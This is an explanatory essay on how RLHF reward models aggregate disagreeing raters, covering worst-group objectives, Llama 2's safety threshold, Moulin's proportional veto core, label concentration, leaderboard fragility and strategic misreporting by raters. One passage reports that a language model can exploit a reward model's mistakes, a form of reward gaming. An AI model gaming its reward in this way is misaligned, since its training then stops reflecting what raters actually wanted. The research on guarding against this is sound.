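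A group can have a high loss because its raters are careless, even if the model doesn't treat it badly. Suppose one group clicks at random. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.69, only when all responses have equal scores. If every group shares the same scores, minimising the worst group's loss would therefore make all responses tie, however strongly the careful raters agreed. This objective gives careless raters the same veto as a minority with a serious objection.

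These conflicts don't arise in Ramesh and colleagues' setup, because the prompt names the group and the model can answer each group differently. They prove that, for a given reward, the ideal policy is then the same whether developers maximise the worst group's reward or the average. Their method therefore corrects uneven learning but doesn't settle disputes over a common response.

Tests of the method used Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The method lowered loss and raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. It gave extra weight to the two countries whose preferred answers the model was worst at identifying before this stage of training.

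### Mixing the average with the worst case

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a pure worst-case objective may lower average performance. They propose a mixture:

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g · L_g + χ · max over g of L_g

The weights μ_g set each group's importance in the average, and χ runs from 0 for the pure average to 1 for the pure worst case. If μ_g is each group's share of the raters, a group with share s has a total weight of at most s + (1 − s)·χ.

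For shared scores in the fasting variant, the dissenter starts with a weight of 0.1 and blocks A once that weight exceeds one third, which happens when χ is above about 0.26. If developers instead mix the average and the minimum of the rewards in the first table, the dissenter blocks A when χ exceeds 0.30. Both versions let developers choose roughly how small a minority can block, whereas the pure minimum ignores the minority's size. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ for particular applications to future work.

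Adjusting a parameter like this still doesn't guarantee each group blocking power in proportion to its share of the raters, which the proportional veto core is designed to provide.

### Reward models for different criteria

Developers can apply the same rules to several reward models that measure different things, such as helpfulness and safety. Xiong and Singh use the same mathematics for this case as for several groups. Here, blocking power belongs to a criterion instead of a group, and how the raters behind that criterion share the power depends on how the developers fitted its reward model.

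Taking the lowest score from several reward models lets any one of them block a response. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 to stop the language model from exploiting one reward model's mistakes. Their reward models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random starting points. This does little for a minority of raters, because each reward model has already averaged the same raters. In the nine-and-one variant, all the reward models would tend to put A first.

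In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed another method, which measures each score from a reference level, passes it through the S-curve σ, takes the logarithm and adds the results. The sum is the logarithm of a product, so the method belongs near the weighted product on the earlier scale. Suppose A scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while B scores 0.5 for both. Adding the raw scores favours A, by 2 to 1, but adding the log-sigmoid scores favours B, by −0.95 to −1.36.

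Safety doesn't have an absolute veto here. If A's safety score rises to −0.3, its total becomes −0.90 and it wins, although B would still win under the minimum. However, raising helpfulness from the reference level without limit adds only 0.69 to the total, so a low enough safety score blocks a response however helpful it is. The reference level serves as the zero point, and moving it can change the winner.

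Meta described a threshold rule in its 2023 paper on Llama 2, an openly released language model. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with scores between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On an unmarked prompt, a blunt answer with 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety would therefore get 0.10 and lose to a hedged answer with 0.60 for helpfulness and a safety score above the threshold. With a safety score of 0.16, the blunt answer would get 0.95 and win. Even below the threshold, the rule isn't a complete veto, because a response with a reward of 0.10 still beats a safe one whose helpfulness score is 0.05. Meta reported that 89% of the responses below the threshold in its safety tests were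 unsafe, and that 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it.

The Llama 2 rule shows that at least one major developer has let one criterion override another. It is weaker evidence about groups of raters because it doesn't identify who objected. Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups, but they are describing research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes MaxMin-RLHF with personalisation, Nash learning and maximal lotteries as methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit. It cautions that some of this work is still in preprint and not yet settled practice.

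## Can blocking power be shared in proportion to numbers?

Averaging rewards lets a large majority override a small group, while taking the minimum lets a group of any size override everyone else. In 1981, Hervé Moulin proposed a rule between these two, in which every group of raters may veto a share of the responses that roughly matches its share of all raters. The responses that no group vetoes form the proportional veto core. Under this rule, the four raters in the fasting example can block the blunt answer, A, but the lone dissenter in the nine-and-one variant can't.

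### How many responses can a group veto?

With n raters and m responses, a group of k raters may veto this many responses:

v(k) = ⌈ mk/n ⌉ − 1

A group gets the largest whole number of vetoes below mk/n, which is always slightly less than its exact share. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) defines a group as blocking a response when every member prefers some set of responses to it and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The group could then force an outcome that all its members like better. The core contains every response that no group blocks.

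With ten raters and three responses, groups of up to three raters have no veto, groups of four to six have one, and larger groups have two. In the six-and-four profile, the four block A because they can veto it and leave B and C, both of which they prefer to A. The six block C, the refusal, in the same way. To block B, the hedged answer, the six would have to remove both B and C, but they have only one veto. B is therefore the only response in the core. In the nine-and-one variant, the dissenter has no veto, and the nine can use their two vetoes to remove everything except A.

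Under Moulin's rule, a group with more than 1/m of the raters can block a response that all its members rank last. The same threshold applied to the Bradley-Terry fit, but there the minority also needed the other raters to agree on a second-best response. Suppose the six still rank A first and the four still rank it last, but each side splits evenly over whether B or C is better. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A and 0.45 each for B and C, so A comes first in the fit. The four can still block A under Moulin's rule, because blocking depends only on the group's own rankings. B and C both stay in the core, although each loses to A by 6–4.

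Under the core, a group with a milder objection must be larger to block a response. If the members of a group all prefer the same j responses to A, they must veto the other m − j to block A, which takes more than 1 − j/m of the raters. The table compares the core with the Bradley-Terry fit for ten responses.

| Responses the group puts above A | Share needed under the fit, if other raters' rankings help | Share needed for the veto core, whatever the others do |
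|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |

The last row also shows that a majority with a shared favourite can be sure of getting it only if it makes up more than 1 − 1/m of the pool. Ianovski and Kondratev open their paper with the six-and-four profile, scaled up to 100 people. They argue that the right choice depends on the decision, and that A might suit a presidential election while B would suit choosing a meeting time.

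### Why something always remains

A procedure called serial veto shows that the many groups holding vetoes can't block every response. As Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) describe it in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, each response starts with n points and each rater has m vetoes. The raters take turns, and each veto removes one point from that rater's least favourite remaining response. A response with no points left drops out. There are as many vetoes as points, so the last response loses its final point just as the vetoes run out.

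No group can block that last response. Suppose k raters all prefer some set of responses to it. While it remains, none of them vetoes anything in that set, because each has a worse response to veto. All km of their vetoes therefore fall outside the set. Each response had only n points, so at least km/n responses must be outside the set, but the group's entitlement is always less than km/n.

Moulin also proved that any rule that treats all raters alike and allows more blocking than this will sometimes block every response. For example, suppose nine raters judge three responses and form three equal camps, each ranking a different response last. If a third of the raters could block a response, the camps would block all three.

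The core respects unanimity, because all the raters together have m − 1 vetoes and can remove everything except a response they all prefer. Serial veto doesn't treat raters quite alike, since the order of turns can change which member of the core survives. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this by having everyone veto at once, at the same steady rate. Among the fasting raters, C runs out of points after 1.67 units of time, A after 2.5 and B after 3, so B wins. In the variant, C runs out first, then B, then A, so A wins.

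### Finding every unblocked response

Developers may want to know the whole core. Checking every group takes 1,023 checks for ten raters and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ianovski and Kondratev found a method that runs in polynomial time by testing one response at a time:

1. Choose whole numbers r and t with r·n = t·m − g, where g is the greatest common divisor of m and n, and t is larger than g·n.
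2. Give each rater r tokens, and let each response other than the one under test hold up to t tokens.
3. Let raters put tokens only on responses they rank below the one under test, and find the arrangement that places the most tokens.
4. If t or more tokens are left over, some group blocks the response. Otherwise it is in the core.

Step 3 is a maximum-flow problem, like finding how much water a network of pipes can carry, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. For ten raters and three responses, r = 5 and t = 17 work. When A is tested in the six-and-four profile, the six can place all 30 of their tokens on B and C. The four rank nothing below A, so their 20 tokens are left over, and A is out. When B is tested, C takes 17 of the six's tokens and A takes 17 of the four's, which leaves 16, so B is in. Testing A in the variant also leaves 16.

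The time to compute the whole core grows in proportion to m · max(n³, m³), where n is the number of raters and m the number of responses. For a thousand raters and nine responses, this takes roughly nine billion steps, which is manageable for one prompt but slow for a hundred thousand.

The core can also be large. If raters rank a fixed number of responses at random, the average share of responses in the core approaches half as the number of raters grows. In simulations with ten raters, Ianovski and Kondratev found that the core contained 71% of the responses when there were ten responses, but only 36% when there were eleven, because each rater could then veto a response alone.

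### What the majority gives up

*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of rules that let developers choose how much to protect minorities. Each rater first gives one point to each of their top h responses, and then casts h vetoes. Each veto first eliminates any responses with no points at the bottom of the rater's ranking, then takes a point from the rater's least favourite remaining response. When h equals the number of responses, every response starts with one point per rater, and the possible winners are exactly the responses in the proportional veto core. When h is 1, only first choices earn points.

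With h = 1, A wins the six-and-four profile because it starts with six points and the other four raters have only four vetoes. With h = 2, A still has six of the 20 points, but the four raters now have eight of the 20 vetoes, so they can remove A and B wins. In general, if a minority ranks A last and everyone else ranks it first, the minority blocks A once its share of the raters exceeds 1/(h + 1), for any h below m.

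The drawback of this protection is higher metric distortion. This measure treats raters and responses as points in a space where raters prefer whichever response is nearer. It is the worst-case ratio of the raters' total distance from the winner to the smallest total any response could have achieved. No rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance can guarantee a ratio below 3. These are Kizilkaya and Kempe's ratios for ten responses, with the thresholds for blocking A.

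| h | Minority must exceed | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 5 |
| 4 | 20% | 9 |
| 9 or 10 | 10% | 19 |

The ratios are worst cases, so they don't show what the average rater would lose on ordinary prompts. If only the farthest rater's distance counts, the worst-case ratio is 3 for every h, even though the protection for minorities clearly grows. Kizilkaya and Kempe don't resolve this discrepancy.

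Unlike the proportional veto core, the rule with h = 1 can also declare a tie between two responses when every rater prefers the same one, if nobody ranks that response first. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, fixes this by adding a small number ε to each response's share of the points. A fixed ε would raise the worst-case ratio above 3, so ε has to shrink as the pool grows. For the ten fasting raters, any positive ε below 1/17 works.

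### Dividing up policies instead of responses

A language model can vary its answers, so a group's vetoes could apply to policies instead of single responses. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. A rater's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A group with share s of the raters blocks a policy if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set fills at least 1 − s + ε of the shape's volume, where ε is a small tolerance. The paper proves that at least one policy is always left unblocked.

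For one prompt with three responses, a policy consists of three probabilities, and the possible policies form a triangle. In the variant with the rewards used earlier, the nine value A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, while the dissenter values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. The dissenter couldn't veto any of the three responses, but can block the policy of always answering A because it is the dissenter's worst policy in the triangle. The nine block the policy of always answering B.

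To find a policy that survives, the algorithm has each rater in turn remove the policies that are worst for them, up to roughly 1/n of the original volume. It then returns the remaining policy with the highest total reward. That policy chooses A about 78% of the time and B about 22% if the dissenter goes first, and each about 50% of the time if the dissenter goes last. Training on the minimum of the two groups' average rewards gave B a probability of 71%, and would have done so however small the dissenter's share was.

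Unlike worst-group objectives, this method has no zero-point problem, because adding a constant to a rater's rewards, or doubling them all, doesn't change which policies that rater prefers. Measuring volumes is the hard part. The number of measurements per rater grows only with log(1/ε), and a randomised algorithm can approximate each one in polynomial time, but Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of raters, situations and actions would require further advances. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text it writes one at a time, has 2.5 billion possible two-token openings, and each is a separate situation. Their experiments used ten simulated people who disagreed about how to monitor five warehouses, and tested other voting rules but not the veto core.

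### Approval votes and full rankings

Approving or rejecting each response is easier than ranking many of them. But *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows that developers can't simply turn approvals into rankings by breaking ties at random. In its example, three raters choose among four responses. Nobody approves the first, and each rater approves two of the other three. Some ways of breaking ties leave the first response as the only one in the core.

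They propose a different guarantee. If more than a share 1 − s of the raters each approve at least a share s of the responses, at least one of those raters must approve the winner. They prove that one scoring rule achieves this for every s at once and that no rule can give a stronger guarantee. Choosing the response with the most approvals gives a weaker guarantee, because it protects only groups larger than a share 1/(1 + s) of the raters.

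Suppose the six approve only A, and the four approve B and C. The optimal rule has to choose B or C, even though A has the most approvals, because each of the four approves two thirds of the responses and together they make up more than a third of the pool. The six approve only a third of the responses, so they would need to make up more than two thirds of the pool to get the same protection. The rule therefore rewards flexible raters, which could also encourage raters to approve responses they don't much like.

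The core only determines which responses may come first, but a reward model ranks all of them. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore extend the guarantee to every place in the ranking. Among m responses, a group that ranks one last can keep it out of place r, and any higher place, if the group's share of the raters exceeds 1/(m − r + 1). With three responses, a group needs more than a third of the raters to keep its last choice out of first place and more than half to keep it out of second. The four can therefore keep A out of first place but not second, and the six can keep C out of both. Only the ranking B over A over C fully meets the condition. Such a ranking always exists, because letting everyone veto at once and ranking the responses in reverse order of elimination produces one.

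Even so, several responses that a group dislikes could all end up near the top. That matters because a trained language model often gives responses other than the highest-reward one. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore define a stronger condition that limits how many responses from a disliked set can rank near the top. Ranking by order of elimination can violate this condition, but they also give polynomial-time procedures that satisfy it. Checking whether an existing ranking satisfies it is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast general way to check.

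Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, apply the idea to choosing a set of options that will apply to everyone, such as a department's rules for supervising students. If two of five proposals will be chosen, a majority that ranks proposals 1 and 2 above 3 and 4 can block at least one of 3 and 4. The approach would suit choosing a constitution for a language model, since the model has to follow all the principles in it.

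### The list of responses still matters

Under the veto core, a group that ranks every version of A below everything else can block all of them only if its share of the raters exceeds A's share of the list. The table compares this with the Bradley-Terry fit for the same lists as before.

| Responses compared | Bradley-Terry fit: minority must exceed | Veto core: minority must exceed |
|---|---|---|
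| One each of A, B and C | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Four versions of A, one B, one C | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| One A, four versions of B, one C | 41.7% | 16.7% |
| One A, one B, nine versions of C | 9.1% | 9.1% |

So the core does not solve the problem of near-copies, and in two of these rows it is more sensitive to them than the fit. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, treat this sensitivity as a virtue, because the mix of responses then gives a standard for how much influence each group deserves. They replace the count of responses with a probability distribution, such as a language model's output. A group blocks a response if all its members prefer the same set of other responses to it, and that set has a total probability above 1 − k/n + ε. If the model insults a minority 1% of the time and is neutral otherwise, that minority can block the insults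 even if it is small.

By the same reasoning, raters may be unable to block a language model's bad habit. If the model gives a blunt answer 80% of the time before training, the four raters can't block blunt answers, because they prefer only the remaining 20%. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that raters must find the distribution of responses broadly acceptable, and suggest drawing it from a base model or from responses written from the viewpoint of randomly chosen people.

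They also show how to find a suitable response without asking every rater about every response. Developers sample a batch of responses, then repeatedly draw a rater at random to delete the worst one until only one is left. The number of samples needed depends on ε and the required confidence, but not on population size. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 responses. If raters compare only two responses at a time, the process takes about 58 million comparisons.

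Far smaller samples did well in their tests. For each of six political topics, a language model simulated 100 people, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements from each person's viewpoint. Each voting rule used only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. The table shows the average tolerance ε needed for the chosen statement to count as part of the core for all 100 people, so lower is better.

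| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous veto | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze, which follows majorities | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Borda came closest to simultaneous veto on all six topics, and Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the standard rules in data from real elections. A Bradley-Terry fit to complete data picks the Borda winner, so it may often come close to proportional blocking power, but it doesn't guarantee it. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement was less reliable. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, its statements sometimes did worse than a random choice.

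### Could developers train a reward model this way?

Pairwise counts, the usual data, aren't enough to guarantee a choice from the core. Take the ten raters from earlier, where six rank A first, four rank A last, and each side splits evenly over B and C. The core contains B and C. Now suppose four raters rank B over A over C, four rank C over A over B, one ranks A over B over C, and one ranks A over C over B. A still beats each rival by 6–4, and B and C still tie. But half the raters now rank B last and the other half rank C last, so the core contains only A. The pairwise counts are the same in both cases and the cores don't overlap, so no method that uses only those counts can choose from the core both times. That rules out the Bradley-Terry fit, majority votes and Nash learning, however much data they get.

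Developers would therefore need many linked judgments. Chooi and colleagues prove that finding a response in the core can require about nm/2 comparisons for n raters and m responses, which is 450 for 100 raters and nine responses to a single prompt. Training a model of each rater to rank the responses would reduce the number of comparisons raters have to make, but errors in those models could create or remove a group's blocking power.

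The ranking still has to be turned into scores. Elimination times under simultaneous veto could serve as rewards, with 3 for B, 2.5 for A and 1.67 for C in the six-and-four profile. However, the guarantees cover only the order of the responses, and the trained model's behaviour also depends on the gaps between their rewards. Developers could instead label each pair by the order of elimination, which can't produce a cycle, and fit a reward model to the labels. Neither approach guarantees anything about responses that weren't on the list, which include nearly everything the language model might write.

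No one appears to have trained a language model this way in published work. Chooi and colleagues come closest, but they use the veto core to choose among finished statements and don't change the model that writes them.

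## How far can a few raters move a fitted reward in practice?

The thresholds for the Bradley-Terry fit assume that all raters have equal weight, but the fit gives equal weight to each label. A rater who submits five times as many labels as anyone else therefore has five times the weight, and a careless or dishonest label counts as much as a sincere one. Researchers have studied several ways a few people can gain influence like this. Their measurements don't establish a veto, which must hold whatever the other raters do, but they give some idea of how much the results depend on a small part of the data.

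### When a few people supply most of the labels

Suppose the lone dissenter in the nine-and-one variant supplies w times as many labels as each other rater, and everyone's labels cover the three pairs evenly. The dissenter's share of the labels is then w/(w + 9), which exceeds the one third needed to block A when w is above 4.5. A dissenter with five times as many labels as each other rater can therefore block a response that the other nine rank first.

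Large differences in workload are normal in crowd work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) examined three datasets of descriptions, questions and checks that crowdworkers produced for images. The busiest 20% of workers did between 89% and 92% of the work.

Preference data can be just as concentrated among a few raters. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. Its raters compared two responses at a time, but if a similar team ranked nine responses to each prompt, three of these busy raters would together supply about 12% of the rankings, above the one-ninth threshold. They could then block a response they all ranked last, if the other rankings allowed it. Anthropic's researchers evaluated their most prolific workers mainly on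 how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, which doesn't show whether the workers' preferences were typical.

Concentration alone doesn't prove that these 20 people changed the reward. If their views were split in the same proportions as everyone else's, a model fitted without them would learn much the same scores. To find out, developers have to repeat the analysis with less weight on the busiest raters. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) did this for attempts to provoke a model into harmful output. About 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attempts, yet controlling for the most prolific workers didn't significantly change the main results. A reward model could still be more sensitive to a few busy raters, because it learns from what raters prefer.

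OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a team of about 40 raters, so each would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels if workloads were equal. Its training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If they chose independently and every comparison was equally contested, this implies a typical split of about 84 to 16. A 16% minority exceeds the threshold for nine responses (one ninth) but not for four (one quarter). However, only a group that consistently dissents together could keep blocking the same kind of response, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether such a group existed.

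Developers can also equalise workloads by having everyone rate the same items. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected harm ratings from 100 people, who each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm) and so supplied 1% of the ratings. The choice of people still mattered, since those with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But the raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the model included interactions between traits, compared with 27.3% for the content of the prompts. A prolific rater's background therefore poorly predicts which way that person will push a reward.

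### How few votes can change a winner

A few labels matter most when a result is close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* by looking for small sets of votes whose removal would put a different model first on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. On these leaderboards, a user sends a prompt to two language models and votes for the better answer, and the votes are used to fit one Bradley-Terry score to each model.

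Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the study estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, dropped the votes that most helped the leader, and refitted the scores to check that the order changed. Refitting rules out false positives, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also change the order.

| Dataset | Who judged | Comparisons | Dropped to change first place | Share |
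|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first. In both votes, the version that had been second lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets have a large effect because each vote pulls on the gap between two models' scores in proportion to how unexpected the result was. If the fitted scores give a strong model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls with a strength of 0.05 and a loss pulls the other way with a strength of 0.95, so one upset offsets nineteen expected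 wins.

MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this, but it also compared only six models, and they found that results are more fragile when the leading scores are close. The problem also occurs outside human preference data, where dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed which NBA team came first.

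The two votes on Chatbot Arena decided first place only because the two versions of GPT-4 were almost level, and Huang and colleagues chose those votes with hindsight. Removing two votes at random would rarely matter. Careless votes aren't selected for their effect, so they have to be more common to change the ranking visibly. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

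These results are for rankings of models, not rewards for responses. Most reward models use the same kind of loss, so unexpected labels should have the most influence there too, and near ties should be easy to flip. But the percentages don't carry over, because a leaderboard score may rest on thousands of votes, while a response in a preference dataset may have a single label. Labels on other prompts can also reinforce or cancel that label through the reward model's shared parameters.

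A reversal also has less effect on a trained language model than on a leaderboard. Suppose that removing one label moves A's reward from 0.01 above B's to 0.01 below. If β is 10 and the model was equally likely to give either response before training, A's odds against B fall only from 1.11 to 0.90. A drops below B in the ranking, but users would hardly notice the change. To block a response in practice, a few labels would have to shift its reward by much more than this.

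### Tracing a reward to particular labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied a similar method to reward models. An influence function estimates how much some quantity f would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence of label i on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on label i, and its gradient ∇ℓᵢ determines how strongly and in which direction that label shifts the parameters θ. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss rises when the parameters move in each direction, so a label has more influence in directions that the rest of the data constrain only weakly. The gradient ∇f converts the parameters' movement into a change in f.

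Min and colleagues chose f to be the reward model's loss on a small validation set of trusted comparisons. A label with a large positive influence makes the model's predictions on that set worse. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so they approximated it and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

In the first test, 6.56% of 15,000 labels from Anthropic's helpfulness data were flipped to favour longer responses. The method gave a flipped label a higher score than an unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best alternative. When labels were flipped to favour flattery instead, it did so 71% of the time.

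They then ran the method on the original labels and asked people to check the 100 it rated most harmful. The checkers judged 47 of these mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 labels drawn at random. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and called the other 15 ties. The method is therefore more useful for finding labels to review than for choosing which ones to delete.

Which labels count as harmful also depends on the validation set. In their test on real data, Min and colleagues used validation comparisons in which the better response was short. A rater who sincerely likes detailed answers would supply many labels that conflict with that standard. In their tests with planted errors, as few as 50 validation comparisons were enough to detect biased labels accurately. This saves work, but whoever chooses those 50 can influence which of 15,000 labels look wrong. If developers correct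 or remove the flagged labels, whoever chooses the validation set may have more effect on the reward than any ordinary rater.

Min and colleagues trace the influence of individual labels, but developers who record who supplied each label could extend the method to raters. They would set f to the reward gap between A and B, add up the influences of one rater's labels, divide by the size of the dataset and reverse the sign. The result would estimate how the gap would change without that rater. The estimate works best for small changes, so for someone who supplied 4% of the data, developers should check it by refitting the model, as Huang and colleagues do. A change in the gap's sign would show only that the rater was pivotal given everyone else's labels.

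### When raters contradict themselves

Some labels may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. They also examined three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

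Adding raters would average out such errors if they were random, but the wording sometimes shifted the whole group's ratings. Two descriptions of how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7 from the same 91 people. A larger group would give a more precise estimate of that difference but wouldn't remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

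inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance in random sets of the same size from that rater's scores)

They split the raters at the median of this ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and labelled the prompt by majority vote, with a cut-off of 50 on the 100-point scale. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and the two counts together are 18.7%. The headline figure therefore probably combines both comparisons.

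Li and colleagues had filled the dataset with borderline cases. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small change in the panel can easily flip a label. If 55% of a large pool calls a prompt harmful, five raters drawn at random will reach the opposite verdict 41% of the time. A typical dataset has more clear-cut cases, so it would probably have fewer flipped labels.

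It's also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Suppose a rater gives every mild request 20 and every severe request 80, whatever its theme. If each theme contains the same mix of mild and severe requests, the ratio will be about 1. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but this rater follows a clear rule. A rater who scores mainly by theme, for example by giving high scores to anything about children, gets a lower ratio and counts as more consistent.

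The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so keeping only that half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues see the gap as evidence that unstable judgments bias the result towards leniency. But a filter that removes mostly lenient raters also changes which views the reward model learns. If the four cautious fasting raters were all among the five most consistent, filtering at the median would raise their share from 40% to 80%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

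### What one rater can gain by exaggerating

Raters may also answer dishonestly to get the model they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this with k raters who each judge a fixed set of comparisons. Each rater's true reward is a weighted sum of features, but the rater may answer as if the weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

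Suppose the two features are detail and warmth. Response X has 0.5 of each, while Y has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth. The developers choose the response with the highest total reward.

| Response | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
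| Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the raters report their preferences honestly, X wins. But rater 1 can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, for example by choosing the colder of two equally detailed answers. X then appears to have no value for rater 1, so Y wins. Rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2 gets no reward.

Taking the minimum, which is meant to protect whoever fares worst, doesn't prevent this. Suppose rater 2 instead gives each feature a weight of 0.5 and so values X at 0.5 and Y at 0.375. If both raters are honest, X wins because its lower reward is 0.5. If rater 1 again feigns a dislike of warmth, X's lower reward falls to 0 and Y wins, so rater 1 gains by appearing to fare badly under X.

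Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one dishonest rater can destroy almost all the value of the result. Suppose nine raters each value X at just under 1/9 and Y at nothing, while a tenth values Y at 0.01 and X at nothing. If the tenth appears to value Y at 1, Y wins, and the total true value falls from almost 1 to 0.01. This works only because the nine raters' values for X add up to less than the 1 that a single rater can claim, so the same lie would fail if each of the nine valued X at 1.

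The paper doesn't measure how often raters exaggerate. In its examples, the dishonest rater also has some idea of how the others will answer. A crowdworker may lack that, which would make it hard to know which lie will work. Deliberate corruption of preference data is a related risk, and other researchers are developing training methods that tolerate a limited share of corrupted labels.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

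Developers could look for a method that never rewards exaggeration, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method must sometimes perform very badly. If rewards are scaled so that the best achievable average is about 1, the worst-case loss is at least

(k − 1)/k

For ten raters, the loss can reach 0.9, which leaves an average reward of only 0.1.

The proof uses a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule involves no chance and can choose any of at least three outcomes, it is strategyproof only if one voter always gets their favourite. Suppose that voter is the first of ten raters and values X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while the other nine value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The rule must choose X, with an average reward of about 0.1, although Y would give nearly 1. Removing every incentive to exaggerate can therefore give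 one rater far more power than they could gain by exaggerating.

Choosing the deciding rater at random spreads this power but doesn't improve the bound. Suppose each rater has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the rest, while everyone values the same compromise at 0.99. A randomly chosen rater picks their favourite, so the average is again about 0.1. The only other strategyproof option is to choose between two fixed responses, which fails when both are poor. Mixing these options at random doesn't improve the worst case either.

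Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive for raters to misreport. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. A rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher weight.

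This works only if the language model can vary every feature independently. The model can then push each feature to its upper or lower limit, so only the sign of each median matters. With exact estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad. If bluntness were the only feature, the four cautious raters couldn't stop the six from getting the bluntest possible answer, however strongly they objected or claimed to object.

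Real responses often involve trade-offs. In the example of X and Y, more detail meant less warmth, and rater 1 gained by misreporting because of that trade-off. The assumption therefore excludes the case that showed the need for a remedy.

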